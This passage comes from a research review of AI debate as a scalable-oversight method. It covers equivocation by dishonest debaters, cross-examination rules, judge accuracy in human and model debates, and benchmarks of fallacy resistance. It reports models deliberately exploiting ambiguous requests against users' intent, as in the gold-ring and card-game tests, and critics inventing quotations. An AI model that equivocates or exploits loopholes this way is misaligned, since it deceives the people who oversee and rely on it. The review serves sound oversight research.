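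| The ice and the air | The claim that the iceberg sinks lower | The air escapes instead of sinking |
| Neither, or a refusal to answer | The evasion | The honest debater rephrases the question, then quotes the unhelpful reply |

The first reply seems the strongest, because the judge can see that the conclusion needs a total and the claim gives only a part. The second is technically right but sounds like a quibble, and it might be clearer to say that the total stays the same. Barnes and colleagues say the honest debater "should be able to reliably win" in the first two cases, but they only hope so for the third. These are predictions, and the researchers do not report how often judges reached the right verdict in each case.

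### Imitating a saved copy

The researchers could not restore a person to an earlier state of mind, so they needed a substitute for the saved copy. At first they relied on the debaters' good faith. If an answer under cross-examination surprised the questioner, the debaters returned to the round where the disputed words first appeared. The debater who had written the words confirmed their meaning, and the two replayed the debate from there so the questioner could choose a different line of attack.

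If a debate ended without any backtracking, each debater had correctly predicted the answers they wanted to use. The researchers treat this as equivalent to both sides having committed to their meanings. The debaters had to act in good faith, because one who expected to lose could otherwise backtrack forever. They also had to tell each other openly what they meant, so that neither was constantly surprised.

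The human version tests only half of the remedy, because the dishonest debater, unlike a saved copy, knows which meaning is convenient and agrees not to exploit it. Barnes and colleagues accept this limitation because they were already persuaded that the rule would give models the right incentives and only needed a version that people could use. Their debates could therefore show whether an honest debater wins once the opponent's meanings are fixed, but not whether saved copies would fix the meanings used by a debater determined to keep them ambiguous.

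The second solution used teams of two and relied less on good faith. One member of each team left the room while the others debated and wrote notes on what they meant, which the judge did not see. If a debater suspected that the opponent had tailored an answer to later events, the opponent's partner came back, read the debate and notes up to the disputed statement, and answered the same question. The challenger's partner then read the whole debate and both answers, and guessed which answer came from the person who had not seen the later rounds. If the guess was correct, the challenger's team won the debate.

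The researchers had not tested this version when they published it. A reader of the report by Barnes and colleagues noticed that a blind guess would be right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge, even if it suspected nothing. A dishonest team with a 20% chance of persuading the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% by challenging.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler version, in which the teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the cross-examination questions directly. This removed the guessing game and gave debaters a reason to write clear notes. But two honest teammates can disagree about what a vague phrase meant, so a contradiction between them is weaker evidence of dishonesty than one between copies of the same model. Barnes and Christiano do not say how often anyone used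 the team version, or how it compared with backtracking.

The substitutes could make cross-examination look either better or worse than it would be with models. The rule might work better with exact copies than it did with people, but a model trained against cross-examination might learn vague or evasive answers that a human debater playing in good faith would never try.

### When the question itself is ambiguous

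Sometimes the question itself was ambiguous. While preparing dishonest arguments, the researchers found that some questions left out so much that the supposedly wrong answer was reasonable. Debaters could be unsure which assumptions to make, and the debate could turn into an argument about definitions. Cross-examination does not help here, because neither debater wrote the question.

The 2020 rules added a third person, the "question-definer", whom debaters could ask what the question meant. In the iceberg puzzle, for instance, a debater might ask whether to ignore the weight of the air in the bubble. Barnes and Christiano kept the definer out of the debate, showing them only the questions about wording, so that they could not favour a side. The definer could read other puzzles from the same set to learn which simplifications were usual, but did not see the answer to the puzzle under debate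 and was supposed to know no more physics than a judge.

A definer of this kind could settle the quibbles that Kenton and colleagues later saw from their trained critic. But it could not stop a debater from using "the iceberg" in two senses, because that double meaning is in the debater's own argument. The two remedies deal with different kinds of ambiguity exploitation, and a researcher could learn little about one from the other.

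Barnes and Christiano also changed the judges' task from deciding whether a claim was true to deciding which of two answers to a question was better, because some claims have no clear truth value. Their example is "the King of France is bald", when France has no king. The change gave debaters less to gain by arguing about what counts as true, though they could still argue about what made an answer better.

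### The published results

In the reports, Barnes and colleagues make two direct statements about whether cross-examination worked: that it "seems to help in practice", and that it seemed promising in several practical examples. They do not report the number of debates, the share of correct verdicts with or without the rule, a control group, or whether judges ever reached the 90% target.

A few good examples would be weak evidence that a protocol meets that target. If "several" meant five and the judges were right every time, a protocol that works 90% of the time would produce that result about 59% of the time, but one that works only 70% of the time would still produce it about 17% of the time. People illustrating a rule also tend to choose examples that fit it well.

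The people who designed the rules also did much of the debating. In one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes argued both sides herself. This is a sensible way to search for weaknesses, since the designers know where to look, but a poor way to estimate how often an independent liar would succeed. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work, which she described as fiddling around with people pretending to be models.

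Several other rules changed during the same period, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to cross-examination. The December 2020 update added a way to contest the overall impression that a set of true claims gives, and a small score penalty for choosing where the debate goes next. The researchers also began to screen judges after getting poor verdicts from workers on Positly, another online recruitment service. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept out careless readers and people who knew too much physics.

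These debates give better evidence that equivocation is a problem than that cross-examination solves it. The iceberg debate is one clear case, which is enough to show that a dishonest debater can use equivocation. To show that cross-examination works, we would need some idea of how often equivocation succeeds with and without it. The debates also couldn't show how often a model would choose to equivocate, because the researchers told people which side to argue and asked them to win dishonestly if they could.

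In August 2020 the team prepared a tougher test. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed a dishonest strategy should win. They would face honest debaters who had practised the recommended strategy, and screened judges would have five minutes for the final round. The team planned to start with a small pilot, fix any flaws in the set-up, and then recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

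The December update does not report how many dishonest debaters took part or how often they won. By then obfuscated arguments had become the team's main concern. Barnes told Filan the following spring that ambiguity was among the problems "we think we just fixed" by changing the rules.

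## Debates without training: how well human and model judges do

Most experiments after 2020 took the rules of debate as given and measured whether debates help a judge find the right answer. The debaters were people or ready-made language models, and the researchers trained none of them to debate. The results give a baseline for how well judges do before debate training, but they reveal little about equivocation. None of the studies reports among its main results how often debaters shifted the meaning of a word, and none let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. In the most recent study, the researchers told the debaters to argue in a way meant to prevent a related trick.

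The studies differ in why the judge needed help. In the earlier ones, the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see or could only skim. In most of the later ones, the judge saw the whole problem but was less capable than the debaters.

### A story the judge has not read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two of the first such studies in 2022, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Both used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. According to Michael and colleagues, who used the same set a year later, the judges had 90 seconds to look at the passage and the debaters could rebut each other at most once. The judges may have learned enough by skimming the passage that they paid little attention to the arguments.

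A debater with only one rebuttal also has little chance to expose equivocation like that in the iceberg debate, because they need another turn to show the judge that the other debater has switched readings. Michael and colleagues mention no count of equivocation when describing these two studies.

In their own experiment, they hid the story from the judge completely. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. The judge then asked questions, stated how likely each answer was, and decided whether to accept a small penalty for another round. As reported earlier, judges were right 84% of the time after these debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did no better after debates (78%) than after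 consultancies (80%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, each with 150 words per round. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

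Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive without changing the models' weights. The debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Stronger selection helped debaters on both sides, but it helped those defending the right answer more, so judges became more accurate. With consultants, who had no opponent, more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate.

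Choosing the best of 16 attempts is the closest these studies come to training, because it favours whatever wins. If equivocation had been the best way to win, and hard to answer, this selection should have helped the wrong side more than the honest side. However, the result doesn't show that the selected arguments contained fewer equivocations, because the honest side may simply have found better evidence. Selection is also mild pressure compared with training, which can reinforce a tactic that a model at first uses once in a thousand debates.

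These percentages are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones argue and judge far better.

### What a verified quotation settles

A debater could invent parts of a story that the judge cannot see. To guard against this, Michael and colleagues highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow. Khan and colleagues used a tool that checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. Either method would expose the made-up quotations that the critic in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment came to rely on.

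Neither method stops a debater from quoting selectively or establishes what a quotation means. Michael and colleagues reproduce a debate between two copies of GPT-4 about why a Soviet spy named Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans. Both debaters quoted Pashkov's line "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". One argued that it showed he wanted to make trouble for the Americans. The other, defending the correct answer, argued that it was part of a plan to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The judge asked each debater why its interpretation was better, but they mostly repeated themselves. The judge called the debate circular and chose the right answer with only 65% confidence.

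Neither debater was equivocating, since each kept to one interpretation. But an equivocator could use a verified quotation just as easily. For example, a story might contain the line "Marsh left the ship before dawn", and the question might be whether Marsh betrayed the crew. The dishonest debater quotes the line, claims that Marsh abandoned the ship, and adds that an officer who abandons a ship betrays its crew. If the opponent objects that Marsh only went ashore for supplies, the debater replies that "abandoned" meant only that Marsh was no longer aboard, which the quotation proves. If the opponent objects that going ashore is not a betrayal, the debater replies that abandoning a ship means deserting it. The quotation is accurate throughout, because the ambiguity is in "abandoned", which is the debater's own word.

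An honest debater could win this argument without mentioning the double meaning, by quoting a later passage in which Marsh returns with the supplies. When people debated the Pashkov question, the honest debater likewise quoted later passages, including one in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished 99% sure of the right answer. Reading tasks may therefore make equivocation look easier to defeat than it is. A story often contains a fact that settles the question, whereas a physics puzzle or a long argument may not.

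The judge's questions partly substitute for cross-examination. In the protocol used by Michael and colleagues, a judge who noticed a vague word could ask the debater what it meant. In pilot debates without such questions, judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. But the judge has to notice the vague word, and the questions go to the live debater. Under the OpenAI rules, the opponent, who has a reason to look for vague words, questions a saved copy of the debater.

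Both teams also had to deal with ambiguous questions. Khan and colleagues used only questions whose answers earlier readers had all rated as unambiguous. Michael and colleagues kept some ambiguous ones, and their debaters rated the official answer as evenly arguable in 10% of cases. They told judges to choose the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so when a question was unclear, debaters argued about what its author had in mind. This works in an experiment with an answer key, but Michael and colleagues point out that an AI system answering real users would have to work out what each user meant, and that debaters might persuade a judge to accept a reading of the question that goes against the judge's own interests.

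### The mistaken verdicts

Michael and colleagues reviewed every debate between people that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often giving a debate several labels. Their percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates.

| Label | Share of mistaken verdicts | Debates, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
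| Dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 2 |

The last label, "Focuses on semantics", is the closest to equivocation, but it describes the question, not what a debater did. A question can depend on a fine distinction even if both debaters use every word consistently. None of the other labels covers equivocation either, although some instances of it could be among the cases in which a dishonest debater played to a false intuition.

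The team's feedback form also asked participants how much each debater had focused on facts or on semantics. That rating would not identify equivocation, because an honest debater who exposes a double meaning is also arguing about semantics.

Still, equivocation cannot have won more than 16% of these debates for the wrong answer, because only 16% of the verdicts were wrong. The true share is probably much lower, given how many other causes of error the researchers found. This upper limit applies only to these debaters and questions. The researchers did not label the debates that judges got right, which would include any failed attempts to equivocate, so nobody can tell from these results how often debaters tried it, or estimate x, the share of equivocations that opponents expose.

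An honest debater can make a good point and still lose because the judge overlooks it, as happened in the nine debates where the judge missed a clear argument. These debates are relevant to a, the share of exposures that the judge accepts, but they can't be used to estimate it because the researchers did not count the clear arguments that judges noticed. Michael and colleagues also mention judges who voted for the wrong side after a dishonest debater convinced them that the honest one had lied. A dishonest debater could similarly mislead a judge by falsely accusing the honest one of shifting meanings.

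### Judges who can see the whole problem

Hidden-text debates can help a judge simply by supplying facts. Equivocation is a fault of reasoning, so a better test is whether debate helps a judge who already has all the facts. Results from such tests are less consistent.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier study led by Zachary Kenton, added mathematics, coding, logic and problems with images to the usual reading task. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend an answer chosen at random. This is a weak baseline, because half the time the consultant is defending an answer it might never have chosen. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The main results do not include a count of equivocations.

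*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) did not assign debaters answers to defend. A proposer model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains over consultancy mentioned earlier, which occurred in three of five model pairings, were between 0.07 and 0.16.

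The gains came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A judge that heard only from the proposer became more willing to approve solutions, right or wrong. A critic gave the judge something specific to check. In one case, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given number. The proposer's program ruled out totals below n for a tree of n points, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The critic pointed this out, and the judge confirmed it by working through a three-point example, where a total of 3 passes the program's test but the minimum is 5.

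Debate worked only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic and judge were about equally accurate, so the judge had little to gain by listening. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to work.

The judges in those two pairings also did less of their own checking in debates. Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input. Among correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss model did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of debates. No human confirmed the labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large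 for small labelling errors to explain.

These judges reported the critic's objections as opinions instead of testing them. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program handled 0 with a special rule, but the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and approved the wrong solution with 99% confidence.

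A judge like this would probably often fail to accept a correct exposure of equivocation. If the honest debater explains that "the iceberg" has changed its meaning and the dishonest debater denies it, a judge that merely reports what each side claims has no basis for choosing between them. It would have to go back and compare the two passages. In the formula from the first section, a would be low even if x were high.

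Even in the successful pairings, judges may be checking the critic's claims less independently than the results suggest. In a later account that added mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report gains in five of eight pairings but suspect that judges are mostly "rubber stamping" what the critic says. For the larger Qwen pairing, which succeeded on programming tasks, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap is expected, because problems that mislead a good critic are probably harder for the judge too. The critic and judge also came from the same family of models and may share blind spots. But if judges do mostly follow the critic, a critic that equivocated would mislead many of them.

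These experiments gave debaters little reason to equivocate, because the critic could agree with the proposer and both could win. A commenter who had worked on adversarial debate objected that this was really "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training. Adding more rounds after the critic's opening made almost no difference to the verdicts of the more capable judges, so whatever helped them was already in the first exchange. Exposing equivocation through follow-up questions, as cross-examination often does, therefore played little part.

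The categories for judge behaviour cover independent checking, taking a shortcut, accepting the proposer's framing of the problem, and inventing a justification for a wrong verdict. There is no category for equivocation, and a judge who missed a change of meaning might fall under any of the last three.

### When the task has two readings

The same team did encounter ambiguity in the tasks themselves. In Elasky and Nakasako's earlier post, *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (February 2026), debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They attributed this to judges endorsing plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the solutions that had failed the official tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced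 much of this to faulty tasks.

One task asked for a program that produces a series of dates. The instructions said that the length should match the number of days in the range, including both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates. The official test subtracted the first date from the last and expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. The disagreement is about whether to count an endpoint, as with the primes "between 5 and 10", but here the ambiguity comes from the task, not from either debater.

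The team then had language models review all 1,140 tasks and flagged 552 whose instructions had at least two reasonable readings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that such tasks are worse for debate than for consultancy, because a reward based on the test gives "free wins" to a critic that truthfully predicts a sensible program will fail it. The team rewrote the instructions or tests of 768 tasks, including many with other faults, and removed four that it could not repair without changing the problem.

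This is the closest any of these studies comes to counting ambiguity, but it counts opportunities to exploit ambiguity, and nobody recorded how many critics took them. The main experiments removed most of these opportunities, because they did not use BigCodeBench and because debaters and judges in the programming debates were told in their prompts to accept any reasonable interpretation of a problem. Under that rule a critic gains less from quibbling, but a proposer could still use one of its own words in two senses.

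### Debaters told to keep to one stance

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, is the only one of these studies with a rule aimed at ambiguity in the debaters' arguments. Its topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology. For each, the researchers wrote a true and a false general position, and ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair over three turns of at most 100 words.

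One topic was supersonic aircraft. The false general position was that they had never existed, and one of the false specific statements was that American policy in the 1970s had focused on exploratory research. The true statement was that policy had restricted an existing market. A debater assigned the research statement might defend it truthfully, perhaps by arguing that officials studied aircraft noise before they restricted flights. It would then be saying almost the same thing as its opponent while appearing to disagree.

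The researchers worried about this because developers train models like Claude to be truthful. They required each debater to argue in line with its general position throughout, so a debater defending the research statement had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. They say they meant the rule to stop debaters from exploiting linguistic ambiguity and drifting towards a shared position in different words.

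The researchers applied this rule to every debate and consultancy. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how often debaters would otherwise have exploited ambiguity in that way, or whether judges would have noticed. The rule also covers only part of the problem, because a debater can keep to one position while changing what a term means. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater maintained that the water would spill over but changed what "the iceberg" meant. The researchers did not report counting either tactic.

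The five experiments with people collected 507 judgments, but the main result comes from the group in which each person read one debate and answered the same question before and after. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), which is consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

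The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Part of its rise may have nothing to do with the debates, because people who simply guessed again would tend to move back towards 50%. Another group, which read a debate and later discussed it together, started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after the reading. A drift back to 50% could not explain that rise, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .118). Debate probably helped people somewhat, though they still gave many wrong answers afterwards.

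Some model judges did better after reading debates, and others did worse. When the researchers gave them no beliefs to start from, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068). Claude Sonnet 4's fall is not quite significant by the usual standard, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancies, so it may have trouble with persuasive text in general. Three small open models also got worse, including Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

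The researchers also told some model judges to begin with a false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The experiment did not test whether a judge's starting beliefs matter for ambiguity too, but they could, since a reader who already accepts a conclusion may be less inclined to check whether a word changes meaning in the argument for it.

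The table compares the studies.

| Study | Why the judge needed help | Main result | Treatment of equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (two studies) | Only 90 seconds with the text | No significant benefit from debate | No count in the account by Michael and colleagues |
| Michael and colleagues | Could not see the text | 84% after debates, 74% after consultancies | No label for it; two errors involved questions about fine distinctions |
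| Khan and colleagues | Could not see the text | People 88% against 78%; models 76% against 54% | Not among the main measures; ambiguous questions left out |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Hidden text or weaker judge | Debate better than consultancy with random sides | Not among the main results |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Weaker judge | Gains in three of five pairings | No category for it; any reasonable reading of a task accepted |
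| Carro and colleagues | Non-expert people or weaker models | People 41.3% to 57.6%; models mixed | No count; rule against one form of ambiguity exploitation |

### Debaters who are bad at lying

Even a careful count of equivocations in these debates might have found few, because untrained models are often poor at defending wrong answers. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant for Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, because its attempts to mislead showed judges that it was wrong. Human consultants defending wrong answers fooled judges 40% of the time.

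*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes another New York University project that ran into the same difficulty. The researchers tried to have non-programmers judge debates about what a piece of code would output. They dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because they could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

A low rate of equivocation before training could therefore mean either that opponents and judges keep the tactic from winning debates or that the models have not learned to use it. Debate training rewards winning, so it could teach the tactic to a model that had seldom tried it. In that case e, the share of debates that contain an equivocation, would rise.

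Human debaters may be poor liars too, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warned. Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too soon. Reading the transcripts cannot rule this out, because a researcher would have to imagine the better strategy and guess whether it would have fooled the judge. Michael and colleagues recommend putting debaters under much stronger pressure to win, which may be practical only with AI systems that debate well. They also advise against using only models already trained to be helpful and honest. If the dishonest side is artificially weak in training, the honest side never practises against the best dishonest tactics, and those tactics may first appear in a later, more capable model, when no opponent has learned to answer them.

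## Can people and models notice a change of meaning?

Nobody counted equivocations in the debates described so far, but researchers have tested some of the abilities needed to expose one. A debater has to notice that a word has changed meaning, and the judge has to resist the argument once someone points this out. Cross-examination also requires copies of an honest debater to give matching answers. The tests suggest that people usually recognise two readings when shown both, but often miss a faulty argument when nobody warns them. Models can notice a redefinition and still accept the conclusion it supports.

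### Choosing the convenient reading

Models can exploit ambiguity without debate training. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and then an ambiguous request that conflicted with it. In one set-up, the model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and had to keep as many as it could while still complying with a user who asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, it always answered "more than one", so it had understood the request.

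Another set-up, a card game, comes closer to equivocation. Its rule has the form "A and B or C", which a player can read as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". In one example, a card earns 10 points if it is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The player's card is black and heart-shaped with an H, so it earns 10 points on the first reading and 90 on the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both readings and claimed 90.

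The researchers also swapped the payoffs, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would gain nothing on average. On their scale, 50 means no advantage and 100 means the model always picks the profitable reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than any other model they tested, but scored far below 100. A version about tax law was harder to interpret, because many models treated paying less tax as what the government would prefer.

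These models switched readings to suit their goal, as the dishonest debater does with X1 and X2. But they were interpreting someone else's words in separate conversations and never had to defend both readings to the same listener, so they exploited ambiguity without equivocating. Still, the result suggests that if untrained debaters rarely equivocate, the reason may not be a lack of ability. The models in this experiment had an explicit goal that favored the convenient reading, and the reward in debate training could create a similar incentive.

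### Seeing both readings

A debater who wants to expose equivocation has to find both readings of the ambiguous words. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can do this, using 1,645 pairs of sentences. In about a third of the pairs, an ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from the other. For example, "John and Anna are married" can mean that they are married to each other or that each is married to someone else, and only the first reading implies that they are a couple. Human checkers accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts to spell out the readings, and about 90% of those written by linguists.

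The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest. A newer test, *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), includes the remark "Drop the lore man", which could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". A model gets full credit only if it explains both meanings.

In the 2023 study, nine crowdworkers looked at each ambiguous pair and chose a single relation between the sentences. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that many of them settled on different readings. The workers then saw possible readings of the ambiguous sentence, and on average 93.7% of them accepted all the correct ones.

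This is encouraging for cross-examination, which shows the judge the competing readings. However, the workers also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which the researchers made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Some decoys may have been fair paraphrases, but people who accept that many might also believe a debater who invents a double meaning.

Automatic fallacy detectors also raise false alarms. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested a classifier on sound arguments that follow the same pattern as a fallacy. For example, citing a climatologist about the climate is reasonable, but it follows the same pattern as citing a talk-show host. The classifier wrongly flagged 58.9% of these sound arguments, compared with 16.6% of the ordinary non-fallacious comments in an existing benchmark. It had learned to recognise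 the pattern of an argument but not to tell whether the argument misused it. Three language models that had not been trained on the benchmark showed the same weakness.

A detector of equivocation could fail in a similar way, although equivocation was not among the eight fallacies in this experiment. An honest debater might use "the iceberg" six times, always meaning the ice and the air together. A detector that reacts to a repeated, ambiguous word would flag this debater as readily as a debater who switches between meanings.

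### People judging manipulated debates

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is more relevant to human judges, who read whole debates. In each debate, two model debaters used the same facts to accuse different suspects over six speeches. The researchers wrote 68 debates about four stories. They left four debates unaltered and added a manipulation to each of the other 64 by rewriting one side's argument and rebuttal. The manipulated side accused the real culprit in half of these 64 debates, so the researchers could separate the effect of the manipulation from the advantage of being right.

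The overall shift towards the manipulated side was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points (−3.9 to 18.0), so they may have had a large effect, no effect, or a small effect in the opposite direction. The experiment found no evidence that fallacies worked better or worse than jargon, padding or anchoring (giving a judge an early impression that shapes later judgments), but it was too small to rule out such differences.

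The seven fallacies were hasty generalization, straw man, false dilemma, inferring a cause from the order of events, judging a claim by its origin, false moral equivalence and begging the question. Judges can often recognise a false dilemma from one sentence, but to recognise equivocation they may have to compare two sentences that are far apart. That could make equivocation harder to catch, but the experiment does not show by how much.

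Six models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They rewrote the rest. If people and models fall for similar tricks, the 8.6 points overstate the effect of a typical manipulation. This matters less if the concern is debate training, which would also select for whatever works on the judge, probably much more strongly.

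No opponent answered the manipulation in this experiment, so it tested what judges notice without help. Only 30% of them could identify the manipulated side afterwards. Those 88 people had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This may mean that noticing a manipulation protects a judge, in which case an opponent who points it out could help. But the researchers asked about manipulation after the verdict, so people who had already rejected one side may have been more willing to call it manipulative.

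Speaking order had a larger effect than the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A study that compares equivocation before and after training would therefore need to balance speaking order, or researchers could mistake its effect for that of training.

### Noticing the trick and giving in

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, used a benchmark called LoFa to measure how well models resist equivocation. It has 1,952 factual questions and about ten misleading arguments for each, covering ten fallacies. A model answers a question and is then given a false claim with no supporting argument, such as that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. If the model answered correctly and does not accept the claim, it is given up to three rounds of argument, all using the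 same fallacy, and answers the question again after each round.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which models had not switched to the wrong answer after three rounds, averaged over four sets of questions. An answer of "don't know" counts as resistance.

| Model | Equivocation | Average over ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 77% |
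| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 89% |

Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better overall but were hardly better against equivocation, where the 70B model did worse than the 8B model. Results also varied by question set, with DeepSeek-V3 resisting equivocation in at least 92% of cases on three sets but only 65% on the fourth, which had yes-or-no questions. All six models tested are now far behind the best, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current models would do.

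Many of the arguments may not have been equivocation in the sense used here, where the debater hides the change of meaning. In one example, about which country hosted the 2022 World Cup, the persuader argues that Brazil was the true "host" because it supplied the tournament's spirit, then because it supplied the most players, and then because a Brazilian network held broadcasting rights. The persuader openly proposes a new meaning each time and even calls one of its own arguments an equivocation.

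Shen and colleagues may have favoured obvious cases, because a model checked whether each argument displayed the intended fallacy and the writing models redid those that didn't. A well-hidden change of meaning would be more likely to fail this check. The writing models could also use invented facts, so a model that gave in may have believed a false statistic instead of being misled by a double meaning.

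The World Cup example still shows that a judge can spot a trick and accept the argument anyway. Llama 3.1 70B objected at first that "host" normally means the country that organises the event and provides the stadiums. By the third argument it was praising the persuader's "semantic pivots" and conceded that Brazil was the host "in a sense". It then chose Brazil over Qatar in the multiple-choice question. A judge like this would lower a, the share of exposures that the judge accepts, even if the honest debater explained the trick perfectly.

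Reasoning before answering may help. GPT-4's resistance to most fallacies improved by 7 to 13% on one set of questions when it was prompted to think step by step. A model might also do better in a real debate, because LoFa has no honest opponent to repeat the correct definition after each attack.

### Questioning models about what they said

No known published experiment tests cross-examination by asking copies of a model what an earlier statement meant. The closest experiments involve questioning models for other reasons.

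In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questions another to find out whether a factual claim is true. The examiner asked six or seven questions on average, and often rephrased the claim to see whether the answer changed. In about half the cases where the examiner caught a false claim, the other model had also answered at least one intermediate question incorrectly. This approach may not catch equivocation, because each statement an equivocator makes can be true on some reading.

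In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system to turn a model's explanation into yes-or-no questions that might reveal a contradiction. One of their examples looks like accidental equivocation on the word "giving". At a charity dinner, one guest donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. When asked who was giving, the model replied that the first guest was giving items and the second was giving information, and concluded that the second guest was the one giving.

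One of the system's follow-up questions was "Is donating items giving?" The model would have to answer no to be consistent with its conclusion, but its own explanation describes donating as giving. A debater could ask a saved copy a similar question. However, in a test with 20 starting questions, evaluators gave full marks to only 45% of attempts by the best version of the system, and another 30% produced no usable question or expected answer. The language models it used are now old, so a current model might write much better questions.

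The judge also has to understand what an answer commits a debater to. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025) studied this in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, using transcripts of real cross-examinations. In one, a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many states and courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that no state ever had. When the prosecutor asked again about courts, he mentioned a case in which testimony that depended on his own had been rejected. His first answer may have been true, but it didn't address courts, the part of the question that could hurt him.

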